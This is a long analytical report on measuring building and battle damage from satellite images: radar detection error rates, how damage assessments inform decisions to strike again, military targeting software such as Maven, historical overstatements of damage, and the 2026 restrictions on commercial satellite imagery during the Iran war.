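The count is more likely to be too low near the front. The program flagged 42.6% of the buildings in the Bakhmut municipality, and where damage is that heavy, missed buildings usually outnumber false alarms. The estimate also leaves out small buildings, and the program had no examples of moderately damaged buildings to learn from. So the total of 400,000 probably includes too many buildings in the west of the country and too few in the east. The two errors may roughly cancel, as they do in the imaginary city with 5% damage, but nobody can tell without checking a sample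 of the buildings.

The same doubts apply to counts for particular kinds of building, which matter a great deal in war crimes investigations. Dietrich and colleagues looked at 1.8 million buildings whose use was recorded in OpenStreetMap and detected damage in 3.6% of homes, 3.5% of educational buildings and 3.6% of medical buildings, or 126 medical buildings in all. If the false-alarm rate across all the medical buildings were 2%, about 70 of those 126 would be intact, so the figure is not a reliable count of damaged hospitals.

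The researchers found no sign that some types of building were damaged more than others, and they call the analysis preliminary. The result is also weak evidence that attackers didn't single out hospitals, because misses and false alarms make differences between building types look smaller than they are. With the error rates measured at the test points, a true gap of five percentage points would appear as about two.

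Dietrich and colleagues published their damage estimates for each building and period, so others can redo the count with a different threshold or without the western regions.

### Why the T-Test scored 0.88 and then 0.757

Ballinger tested the T-Test across eight Ukrainian cities and reported an AUC of 0.88. Dietrich and colleagues ran the method on their 14 test areas and reported 0.757, compared with 0.813 for their random forest. Much of the drop from 0.88 to 0.757 comes from differences between the two tests.

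| | Ballinger's test | Dietrich and colleagues' retest |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged examples | Every building without a UNOSAT point | UNOSAT's damaged places, as they were in 2021 |
| Reference period | The year before the invasion | February 2020 to February 2021 |
| Score for each example | Average over the building | Highest of nine pixels around the point |
| Weighting | By building area | None |
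| Thresholds | All, for the AUC | One, a t-value of 1.63 |

Part of the gap between 0.757 and 0.88 comes from how the scores were calculated. An AUC should summarise a method's results at every possible threshold. The retest's 75.7% is exactly the average of the T-Test's recall (76.3%) and its success rate on undamaged examples (75.1%), which is what the AUC formula gives for a single threshold. The random forest's score works the same way and falls from 81.3% to 71.9% at the higher threshold, whereas a full AUC doesn't depend on which threshold the user picks. A single-threshold figure is normally lower than the full AUC, so 0.757 and 0.88 aren't the same kind of score.

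With equal numbers of damaged and undamaged buildings, Ballinger's F1 score for Ukraine was 0.85. The retest's error rates would give about 0.76 on a similarly balanced sample. Ballinger's area weighting probably explains some of this nine-point gap, since large buildings are easier to assess by radar. The retest's use of the highest of nine pixels probably contributes too, because Ballinger had chosen the threshold for building averages, and a maximum will exceed it more often at intact places.

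However, some of the buildings Ballinger counted as undamaged had probably been hit after UNOSAT's assessment or missed in it, which would lower his score.

Neither test is neutral. Chernihiv and Kharkiv supplied 61% of the retest's data, which helps the T-Test because Ballinger had used both cities when choosing its threshold. The random forest also had an advantage, because it had learned from examples built in the same way as the test examples. Its lead of about six points in the retest is plausible, but could easily be smaller in another team's test.

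### Single scores, leaks and new events

In their October 2026 review, Cioppa and colleagues criticise the field for relying on single scores. They object that the AUC describes a family of programs, one for each threshold, while a user has to work with just one. F1 ignores the intact buildings that a program correctly leaves unflagged. It also depends on which class counts as "positive", so in a city where most buildings are damaged, treating "intact" as the class to be found could change which program looks best.

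Averaging scores across cities can also be misleading. In the two imaginary cities, precision is 8% where 0.5% of buildings are damaged and 95% where half are, so the plain average is about 51%. But 85% of all the flagged buildings are damaged, because most of the flags are in the more heavily damaged city. Cioppa and colleagues recommend an average that accounts for such differences.

Test data can leak into a program's development. The most obvious way is to take training and test buildings from the same place, as one team did in Palu, Indonesia, after the 2018 earthquake and tsunami. The program can then score well by learning what Palu's roofs look like rather than how to recognise damage. Data can also leak more slowly when developers repeatedly submit answers to a test whose data stay secret. They learn from each score whether their last change helped, so they can end up fitting their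 program to data they have never seen. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks, and they acknowledged this risk.

Cioppa and colleagues take their main evidence on unseen events from BRIGHT, a dataset of 14 natural and man-made disasters. Its benchmark scores programs by overlap. For each class, this is the area that both the program and the labels put in the class, divided by the area that either does, and the results are averaged over the classes. Programs trained with labels from the event scored around 50%, and those trained without them scored below 40%. Adding a few labelled examples from the new event raised the lower scores by four to six points. Cioppa and colleagues also cite a contest on detecting illegal waste dumps, in which every entry did acceptably on the ordinary test but none had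 a higher F1 than random guessing on the hidden data.

They conclude that researchers have no reliable way to predict how a program will perform on new data, or even how it will rank against others. They want contests to rank programs using several scores and to keep some test data permanently secret. Ranking is useful to an agency choosing which program to buy, but much less useful to someone with a finished map of a bombed city, who needs the actual recall and false-alarm rate there to correct a total or judge a single flagged building.

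### What a published estimate should disclose

Anyone who publishes a damage total should state the dates and area it covers, the grades of damage it includes, the smallest building size counted and the source of the building outlines. Dietrich and colleagues did this, so a reader can see that "400,000 buildings" excludes sheds and small houses.

The publisher should also say how many buildings nobody could assess. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, the developers of the damage-mapping platform HASTE mapped about 72,000 buildings on the coast. According to *HASTE* (2026), they flagged 8,400 as damaged, or 12% of those they could see, and marked 3,000 hidden by cloud as "unknown". If they had counted the hidden buildings as intact, readers couldn't have known that the true number of damaged buildings might be up to 3,000 higher because of cloud alone. Where results from several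 satellite images of the same building differed, they recorded the disagreement so that a reviewer could look again.

The threshold should come with its recall and false-alarm rate, the number of buildings or points behind each rate, and the place and period they came from. Precision alone isn't enough, because it changes with the base rate. The precision of Dietrich and colleagues' program was 90% on its test data but would be 48% in the imaginary city with 5% damage. The rates should also be for the unit being counted. If the estimate is a number of buildings, a test on points or pixels is a poor substitute for a test on buildings.

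A total needs a range and a written explanation of the correction and its assumptions. The estimates for single buildings should also be available for others to check, but if publishing those estimates could endanger people, the publisher can give them to trusted reviewers instead. A list that names individual buildings should include the share of its entries that somebody has confirmed from a sharper image or a site visit.

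## How damage assessments feed decisions to strike again

In the US military, the assessment of each target leads to a re-attack recommendation, which goes to the commander who chooses what to strike next. A commander may have only hours to decide whether to bomb a target again, while an aid agency can wait weeks for a damage map and correct it later. The commander's decision also concerns one building, so a good estimate of total damage is little help.

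### One target, from strike to recommendation

If an aircraft bombs a missile store dug into a hillside, the first evidence comes from the crew and the aircraft's targeting camera, which might show the bomb hitting the entrance and then a cloud of dust. According to a former senior defense official in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon brass tout destruction of Iran's drone arsenal* (2026), quick assessments rely on the weapon systems that made the strike, and analysts redo them more methodically if new intelligence calls for it.

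Next, a drone may film the site. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told The Washington Times (2026) that an MQ-9 Reaper can circle a building and show whether it is mostly intact. Drones can do this only where the attacker controls the air, and a month into the 2026 war, Iran's forces still contested large areas of their airspace. A satellite may add a sharp photograph the next day, and signals units can check whether the site's radios have stopped transmitting.

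Intelligence analysts then grade the damage and attach a level of confidence, which American analysts express as possible, probable or confirmed. In this case, they might call severe damage to the entrance "confirmed", because the drone filmed the collapsed rock, but the loss of the missiles inside only "possible", because no sensor can see through the rubble. If an official later tells reporters that the store was "destroyed", the reporters will not learn that the analysts confirmed only the damage to the entrance.

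The recommendation also depends on how the weapon performed. If the bomb failed to explode, another of the same type might destroy the missile store. If it exploded as designed and the store survived, the planners need a heavier bomb or a different aim point. They can also advise waiting, since a blocked entrance may keep the missiles out of use for weeks, and they can use a drone to watch for anyone digging them out.

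Analysts advise on whether to strike again, but a commander makes the decision. In principle, a second strike follows the same steps as the first. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes these steps. Intelligence staff keep a list of targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools, a specialist matches each target with a weapon, a lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences, and operations staff write the orders. The process can be much faster for dynamic targets, which turn up during the fighting and aren't in the original plan. According to DefenseScoop, these made up more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war.

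### Where software comes in

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It is the US military's main software for finding and striking targets, and it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for people and vehicles. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a single map that combines many sensor feeds. A user can pick a target on the map, compare the available weapons, order the strike, and watch the effects through the same feeds.

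Published accounts describe different roles for Maven in damage assessment. *Building the Tech Coalition*, CSET's study of an Army corps that helped develop the system, reports that Maven can be used to store assessments. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that it can review damage reports and produce new target lists in minutes. Summarising analysts' written reports is much easier than judging damage from an image, and a language model could do it without processing images of the target.

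Defense One lists assessing strike damage as one of Maven's three core functions and reports that this part of the system is older than the language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, that the Pentagon later connected to it. It also quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "assess battle damage at speeds not previously possible" in Iran. Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours*, which relays the Post's reporting, also describes AI tools that evaluate strikes once they are under way. None of these accounts explains whether a program grades the damage itself or only helps an analyst do it.

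Companies that sell such tools promise much more. *ИИ укажет, кого уничтожить первым* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the American satellite firm BlackSky won several research contracts in 2026. Under one, its software is to compare images from before and after an attack, find the destruction and help determine whether the target still works. Trained specialists are still supposed to draw the final conclusions. BlackSky did not disclose the customers, contract values or delivery dates. Its satellites' sharpest images have 35-centimetre pixels, about as fine as those in the disaster dataset xBD, so the software would have the same difficulty with holes in roofs and damage indoors. Inferring from such images whether a target still works is even harder.

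It is hard to find out whether earlier promises of faster damage assessment were kept. In 2021 the US Air Force gave a small-business award to Athenium Analytics, a company that already sold software for assessing damage to commercial buildings. According to the award summary in InKnowVation, a database of such awards, the work would lead to battle damage reports written by algorithm and available much sooner. The summary describes what the company intended, so it isn't evidence that any unit used the result.

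Israel's best-known military AI systems identify targets. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes the Gospel, which reportedly selects buildings and other structures, and Lavender, whose database at one point listed 37,000 people as potential targets. Neither system, as described, checks the results of a strike. In Ukraine, under a government scheme that news organisations described in 2025, drone units upload video of their hits, officials check it, and the units spend the points they earn on new equipment. The scheme gives Ukraine an unusually large collection of filmed strikes, but it also gives units a reason to present doubtful hits as kills.

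No military is known to have published a recall or false-alarm rate for software that assesses battle damage. The closest public figures are for recognising targets. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are old, and Maven has probably improved a great deal since. Recognising a tank is also easier than judging whether it still works, since a tank that a missile has disabled without setting it on fire may look much like a working one.

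### What Maven's record shows about finding targets

The most detailed public study of Maven's effects on civilians is about finding targets, not assessing damage. Namir Shabibi published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* in November 2026 with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and The Intercept, an American news site. The Pentagon introduced Maven's software at a base in Somalia in December 2017, after training it on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi (2026) found no evidence for advocates' claims that the software reduced harm or made strikes more accurate.

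Deaths rose after Maven arrived, but this does not prove that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software aided. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017, and strikes there became more frequent. The study is stronger evidence against the claim that AI had already made these strikes safer.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), in the version on Airwars' site, also traces Maven's part in a strike near Barisha, in north-western Syria, in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most surveillance was trained there. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from an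 olive press. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Such decisions can distort the evidence about how well software performs as well as the count of victims. For example, if developers had used the official record of the raid to test Maven, finding that vehicle would have counted as a success.

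### A hundred targets and twenty-four new strikes

Because error rates are unpublished, this example uses invented ones to show how mistakes affect decisions to strike again. Suppose an air force strikes 100 missile launchers and destroys 80. A program then uses images to classify each launcher as destroyed or not, and is correct for 90% of the destroyed launchers and 80% of the rest.

| | Destroyed | Survived | All |
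|---|---|---|---|
| Program recommends a new strike | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Program recommends no new strike | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the commander follows every recommendation, the air force makes 24 new strikes, and 8 of them hit wreckage. Although the program is right about 88 of the 100 launchers, a third of the new strikes are needless. The official count would be 76 destroyed, close to the true 80, but it would include four launchers that can still fire and that the program did not recommend striking again.

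The best threshold for ordering a strike depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a launcher survived, V the harm it would do if left alone, and K the cost of striking it again, including the weapon, the danger to the crew and the expected harm to civilians. If a second strike is certain to destroy a surviving launcher, it is worth making when:

p × V > K, or p > K ÷ V

Suppose a surviving launcher would do 10 units of harm. In an empty desert, the downside of a new strike might be 1 unit, so the commander should order it if there is more than a 10% chance that the launcher survived. If the launcher stands near houses and the expected civilian harm raises the downside to 4 units, the threshold rises to 40%. If it stands beside a crowded apartment block and the downside is 8 units, the threshold is 80%.

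The totals below compare the cost of three program settings for the same 100 launchers, counting K for every new strike and V for every survivor that the program misses.

| Setting | New strikes | Needless | Survivors missed | Total cost if K = 1 | If K = 4 | If K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 43 | 24 | 1 | 53 | 182 | 354 |
| Middle | 24 | 8 | 4 | 64 | 136 | 232 |
| Cautious | 12 | 2 | 10 | 112 | 148 | 196 |

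The setting that most readily recommends another strike works best in the desert, the middle setting near houses, and the most cautious setting beside an apartment block. An air force that used the same setting everywhere would either leave too many launchers working in the desert or drop too many bombs on cities.

If new strikes near houses killed an average of one civilian for every two strikes, the middle setting's 24 strikes would kill about 12 people, about 4 of them in strikes on wreckage. Under the eager setting, about 21 or 22 would die, 12 of them in needless strikes. The estimate of civilian harm made for the original strike may also be too low for the second, because rescuers and relatives often gather at a bombed site.

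The probability of survival also matters under the laws of war, which forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. Bombing a wreck brings no such advantage, so a commander can expect much less from attacking a launcher that has a 25% chance of still working than from attacking one that almost certainly works. A commander who treats the program's answer as a simple "survived" therefore overestimates the military advantage of striking.

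Looking again is often better than striking again right away. In the middle setting, filming the 24 listed sites by drone could take most of the 8 wrecks off the list before another strike. The drone could find the 4 surviving targets that the program missed only if it also filmed sites classified as destroyed. The missed targets are probably the hardest cases, such as launchers in tunnels, and the program may misjudge them again on the next day's image.

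### Iraq, Kosovo and Fordo

Later evidence has repeatedly shown that militaries overstated the damage they did during a war. In 1991, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study the US Air Force commissioned after the war, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Crews had probably hit decoys, trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on their sensors.

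Commanders in that war also disagreed over how many tanks had been destroyed. They wanted air strikes to destroy about half of Iraq's armour in the area before ground troops attacked, so the count affected the date of the offensive. Central Command's staff distrusted the pilots' reports and counted only a third of the tanks that crews of A-10 ground-attack aircraft said they had destroyed. Intelligence analysts in Washington, working mainly from satellite images, could confirm far fewer than Central Command counted. Like the epidemiologists' correction for false alarms, the discount could make the total more accurate but could not identify which tanks had been destroyed.

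The 1999 air war over Kosovo produced the most striking gap, because investigators could walk the ground soon afterwards.

| | US announcement, June 1999 | NATO's review, September 1999 | Wrecks found by a US Air Force team, as Newsweek reported in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

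The Pentagon disputed Newsweek's account. Yugoslav forces had time to remove damaged vehicles, and NATO's review also used cockpit video, witnesses and satellite images. A count of wrecks is therefore a minimum, and the true figures probably lie between the last two columns. Yugoslav troops had built many decoys, which would have raised the pilots' totals without leaving wrecked tanks behind.

On 22 June 2025, in Operation Midnight Hammer, US forces bombed the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. President Donald Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Two days later, MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported an early intelligence assessment that the strikes had set the programme back only a few months. The White House called the leaked assessment "flat-out wrong".

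The argument mixed a word that suggests physical destruction, "obliterated", with an estimate of how soon Iran could resume its work, "a few months". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the president by citing CIA, Israeli and international reports that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme and delayed it by years, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, left the battle damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

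Fordo lies deep inside a mountain, so satellite images are of little use there. Rafael Grossi heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors Iran's nuclear sites. He expected the underground damage to be very significant but said nobody could yet assess it fully, according to *Effects of US Strikes on Iran Debated as Trump Claims Certain Obliteration* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Intel community's 'final' assessment on Iran strikes* (2025) reported that the intelligence agencies had still not finished their assessment almost three weeks after the strikes.

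By March 2026, Grossi was saying that the strikes had "considerably rolled back" the programme but that much of it had survived. He did not know where about 900 pounds of highly enriched uranium was, and he told CBS News that only inspectors on site could establish the state of the equipment. The Washington Times reported a widely held view that the strikes had set Iran back at least a year. The claims that the programme was "obliterated" and that it was set back "a few months" both look wrong on the evidence so far, though no inspection has settled the question.

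Technology only partly explains such errors. According to a Just Security essay on the Iran dispute, analysts under President Barack Obama complained that Central Command pressured them to give a rosier picture of the campaign against Islamic State. In Vietnam, US commanders inflated body counts and undercounted enemy militia. Better software could not correct for officials who announce results before analysts have reached them.

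### Assessment at 400 targets a day

Software that finds targets faster also leads to more strikes that need assessing. CSIS cites an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the speed of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that drew on more than 2,000 staff. If damage assessment does not speed up as much, the backlog grows or people cut assessments short.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about the Lavender software. They said that in earlier wars, officers had routinely checked after a strike whether the intended person was dead and how many civilians had died, for example by listening to relatives' phone calls. In Gaza, they said, the army dropped this check for low-ranking militants whom the software had marked, to save time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might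 be one, and described its systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

Without that check, nobody in the targeting process would have learned from these strikes how often Lavender picked the wrong person, or how many civilians died for each man on the list. The officers spoke anonymously to one publication, but they were specific about which step was missing and why.

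In Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and then settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. If a careful assessment took an analyst two hours, 400 targets a day would require 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts, not counting time to reassess older strikes. At the hypothetical program's error rates, assessing 13,000 targets would lead to about 1,040 unnecessary repeat strikes and leave about 520 working targets off the restrike list.

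The official figures mostly counted strikes. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed more than 11,000 "targets struck" by 28 March. It gave a damage figure for ships, but combined damaged and destroyed vessels in one total. Brad Bowman, a former Army officer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Washington Times that readers should watch for the difference between damaged and destroyed, because Iran can repair what is only damaged.

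At a briefing on 8 April, just after a ceasefire, Caine said that US forces had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences and more than 2,000 command-and-control nodes. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that the node count might reflect targets struck rather than capabilities eliminated, and that she would want to know the classified confidence levels. A former senior defense official thought Caine's numbers reasonable and defended the military's process as methodical, but questioned what counted as a node, which could be a radio relay or a headquarters.

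Missiles were the hardest to count. In late March, five people familiar with US intelligence told Reuters that the United States could be certain of having destroyed only about a third of Iran's missiles (Cyprus Mail, *US can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed*, 2026). Four of them said strikes had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. On 26 March, the day before Cyprus Mail published the report, the president had said that Iran had "very few rockets left".

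Even the share depended on uncertain estimates of Iran's pre-war stock, which ranged from 2,500 missiles to about 6,000, so a third could mean between about 830 and 2,000. Iran kept many of its missiles in more than a dozen large underground facilities. It kept launching from Bid Kaneh, a heavily bombed base, and those launches were better evidence of what still worked there than any image of the surface.

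By May, US intelligence had concluded that Iran still had about 70% of its pre-war missiles and 75% of its mobile launchers, according to a Washington Post report cited in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. The May missile figure is consistent with the March one, despite appearing to reverse it, if the analysts counted most of the buried missiles as retained. The assessments also suggested that the president and his military advisers had overestimated how much damage US forces could do to missile sites, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

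Damage to ships was easier to assess, since a sunk frigate is visible and cannot be moved into a tunnel. A US official told CBS News that damage assessments showed the strikes had destroyed much of Iran's conventional navy. But the Revolutionary Guard's separate fleet of small boats remained partly intact and was holding up oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. A correct assessment of the warships was therefore little help in judging whether Iran could still close the strait.

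The public record shows that officials announced results in Iran before analysts were sure of them, and that strikes came at a far faster pace than earlier staffs had handled. None of this shows that US forces skipped assessments. Defense One argues that the speed also overwhelmed target checks before the strikes, as with the school in Minab, although officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause there. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned that people may approve the software's recommendations as a formality.

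The military replies that people remain in charge and that the software gives them more time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. When reporters asked about the intelligence on Iran's missiles, the Pentagon's acting press secretary, Joel Valdez, called the coverage "disgraceful" and the operation a historic accomplishment. His statement included no competing estimate of how many missiles were left.

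Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) mostly did not blame the software. They said it had largely done what its makers designed it to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for military victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the strait.

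## What happens when satellite images are withheld

Outsiders who wanted to check official claims about the Iran war needed recent, sharp satellite images. In March 2026, the American companies that take many of these images began withholding them, at first for days and then indefinitely. The US government asked for this rather than trying to order it under its licensing law, and the companies either agreed or cited their own policies.

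### The ways to restrict an image

Since 1992, American companies have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to operate an imaging satellite. Each licence includes a provision known as shutter control, which lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), a report in the Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used this power. An order would be hard to challenge in court because it would go to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, and so would mostly avoid the constitutional protection against censoring the press in advance.

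A 2020 revision weakened shutter control. Restrictions must now cover the smallest area, for the shortest time, that security requires. Officials also accepted that foreign satellites can supply much of the same data, and exempted American satellites whose images are no better than those foreign firms sell.

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1996, forbids American companies to release satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those already on the market. For more than two decades officials kept the limit at 2 metres per pixel and applied it to the Palestinian territories too. In 2020 they lowered it to 0.4 metres. A house 10 metres square fills 25 pixels at the old limit and 625 at the new one, so until 2020 images of Gaza from American companies could show a collapsed house but little of the damage to one still standing. The amendment doesn't apply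 to foreign companies.

A government can also buy the images so that nobody else gets them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country in high resolution, and the Pentagon bought all of its available time. This worked because there was only one seller, and it would be far more expensive now that there are more.

In 2026, the US government restricted satellite images mainly by asking companies to withhold them. Ollie Ballinger, who developed the Pixel-Wise T-Test, said in Ballinger and Toombs (2026), *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, a New York Times Opinion video, that companies comply because "the American government is their biggest customer." Planet Labs' defence and intelligence work grew by more than 50% in 2025. Requests also have a legal advantage for the government. The 2020 limits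 on area and duration apply to orders, so a company that voluntarily withholds images of a whole region indefinitely breaks no rule, and there is no order for anyone to challenge.

A company can also restrict images under its own terms. Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it has reserved the right for years to tighten access during conflicts. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that Vantor can limit who orders new images, and who buys existing ones, of areas where American or allied forces are operating or that adversaries are targeting. Those conditions could fit most wars that involve an American ally.

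### Gaza, Ukraine and the Red Sea

Companies and governments had used several of these methods shortly before 2026. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar limited or delayed images of the area. In May 2024 Ukraine announced that satellite companies, which it did not name, had agreed at its request to restrict images of its territory that Russia might exploit. In 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to the commercial images that the U.S. government buys.

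Authorities can also withhold images from public satellites. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* reported that European authorities appeared to have restricted public access to images from Sentinel-2, the optical counterpart of the Sentinel-1 radar satellites. The United States had accused a Chinese company of supplying images that helped the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, to target American warships.

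Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, called the 2026 limits "business as usual" and told CJR that the difference was that the public knew about them. CJR describes their scope and duration as unprecedented. Both can be right, since Raymond was talking about the practice of limiting images and CJR about the scale of these limits.

### The 2026 restrictions

In the first week of the Iran war, journalists received Planet's satellite images almost at once. On 2 March CNN published an image of a still-smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack. The next day, The New York Times published a survey of damage to US bases in the Gulf.

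On 6 March, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. An AFP report carried by Al-Monitor said the delay did not cover Iran, but in practice the restrictions may have gone further. Hvylya, summarising an analysis in The Economist, describes a researcher who found on the same day that images of the Iranian coast he had viewed a day earlier were no longer available.

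The following week, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and expanded it to cover all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Reuters, in Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), dates the notice to customers to 9 March, while CJR dates it to 11 March. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. Al-Monitor reported that Vantor was by then also delaying or blocking images of the region.

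On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to voluntarily withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet applied this to images taken since 9 March and expected it to last until the conflict ended. It would release images case by case for urgent needs or "in the public interest". Under the 14-day delay, images from 9 to 21 March should have reached customers by 4 April, so the new policy presumably withdrew almost two weeks of images that had already been released.

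The policy outlasted the ceasefire of early April by about three months. The Hebrew edition of Israel National News (2026) reported that in early July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, and that they show damage at almost 800 Iranian military sites. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), relaying a BBC analysis, uses the same number for the places whose images Planet had made available again, which could include undamaged ones.

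The reopening came just before the United States resumed its attacks on Iran, which Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) dates to 7 July. A week later, the restrictions spread to Europe's free satellite data. EU governments accepted a US request to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours, according to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), dated 13 July.

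The coordinates in the decision's annex enclose about 100,000 square kilometres of open sea. The delay could hide a ship's position for a day, but it did not affect any map of bombed buildings, although news reports made it sound like a loss for damage mapping. It showed that Europe would delay free data when Washington asked. On 29 July the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication null and void without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the delay ended.

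Access improved in the autumn, at least for some buyers. On 6 October the image reseller Apollo Mapping wrote in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that zones where it could not deliver sharp images, including some in parts of Europe and North America, had been in place for six months but had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks as tensions eased. The notice may be somewhat optimistic, because Apollo Mapping wanted its customers to start ordering again.

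Ballinger's video, published on 11 November, described a blackout for much of the year. Abdel-Ghani's summary of the video for Egypt Independent, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), reported that the limits still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no US forces are officially stationed. On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also listed Gaza and southern Lebanon among the places affected. On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that companies were still limiting access to images of the Middle East. So the zones were smaller than in April but still in force.

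The rules may become permanent. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. According to NEWSru.co.il, supporters expect this to give the government tighter control over what companies can sell worldwide.

### What each loss does to an estimate

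Radar methods can keep running during a blackout because Sentinel-1's images are free. But researchers lose the means of checking the results, because UNOSAT's damage labels come from the high-resolution photographs being withheld.

Suppose a radar program flags 4,000 of the 100,000 buildings in an Iranian city, and its makers know from other wars that it usually finds 60% of damaged buildings. If it wrongly flags 1% of intact buildings, the corrected estimate is about 5,100 damaged buildings. If it wrongly flags 3%, the estimate is about 1,750. Checking a few thousand buildings in sharp satellite photographs would largely settle which rate applies. Without the photographs, a careful publisher would have to report a range so wide that it is nearly useless, and a less careful one might publish the uncorrected count of 4,000.

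The T-Test is also harder to apply in Iran because its reference period is the year before a war, and the year before February 2026 includes the strikes of June 2025. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal review of images, describes a missile base in Dezful that was hit in June 2025 and again in March 2026. A pixel there would already have changed during the reference year, so its normal variation would look larger and the second strike would stand out less or not at all. An analyst can avoid this by ending the reference year in May 2025, but only if someone knows that the site was hit before.

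Gaps between images also make strikes harder to date. With daily photographs, an analyst can date a strike to within a day. With Sentinel-1 images, the window is six or 12 days. If the only photographs available are from 8 March and 4 July, and a building is intact in the first and gone in the second, the analyst knows only that it disappeared sometime in those 118 days. In Iran, that period included about a month of bombing and almost three months of ceasefire. A missile may have destroyed the building in March, or its owner may have cleared it in June after it was damaged.

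Some of this loss is temporary. Planet's satellites photograph most of the world's land about once a day whether or not anyone can buy the images, so opening the archive in July brought back many of the dates. But companies take the sharpest images mainly to order, so the ones nobody could order in April were never taken, and a later change of policy can't recover them.

People repair damage while images are withheld, so a late picture can make an accurate wartime report look exaggerated. The Times of Israel reports that strikes in early March damaged the road to a missile base at Kangavar, in western Iran, and that several weeks later a newly paved road led to the base's entrance. When images of Bushehr, on the coast, became available again, the BBC's analysts could see runway craters, some of them already filled. If crews repaired a quarter of the remaining damage each month, a photograph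 taken four months after the strikes would show only about a third of the original damage.

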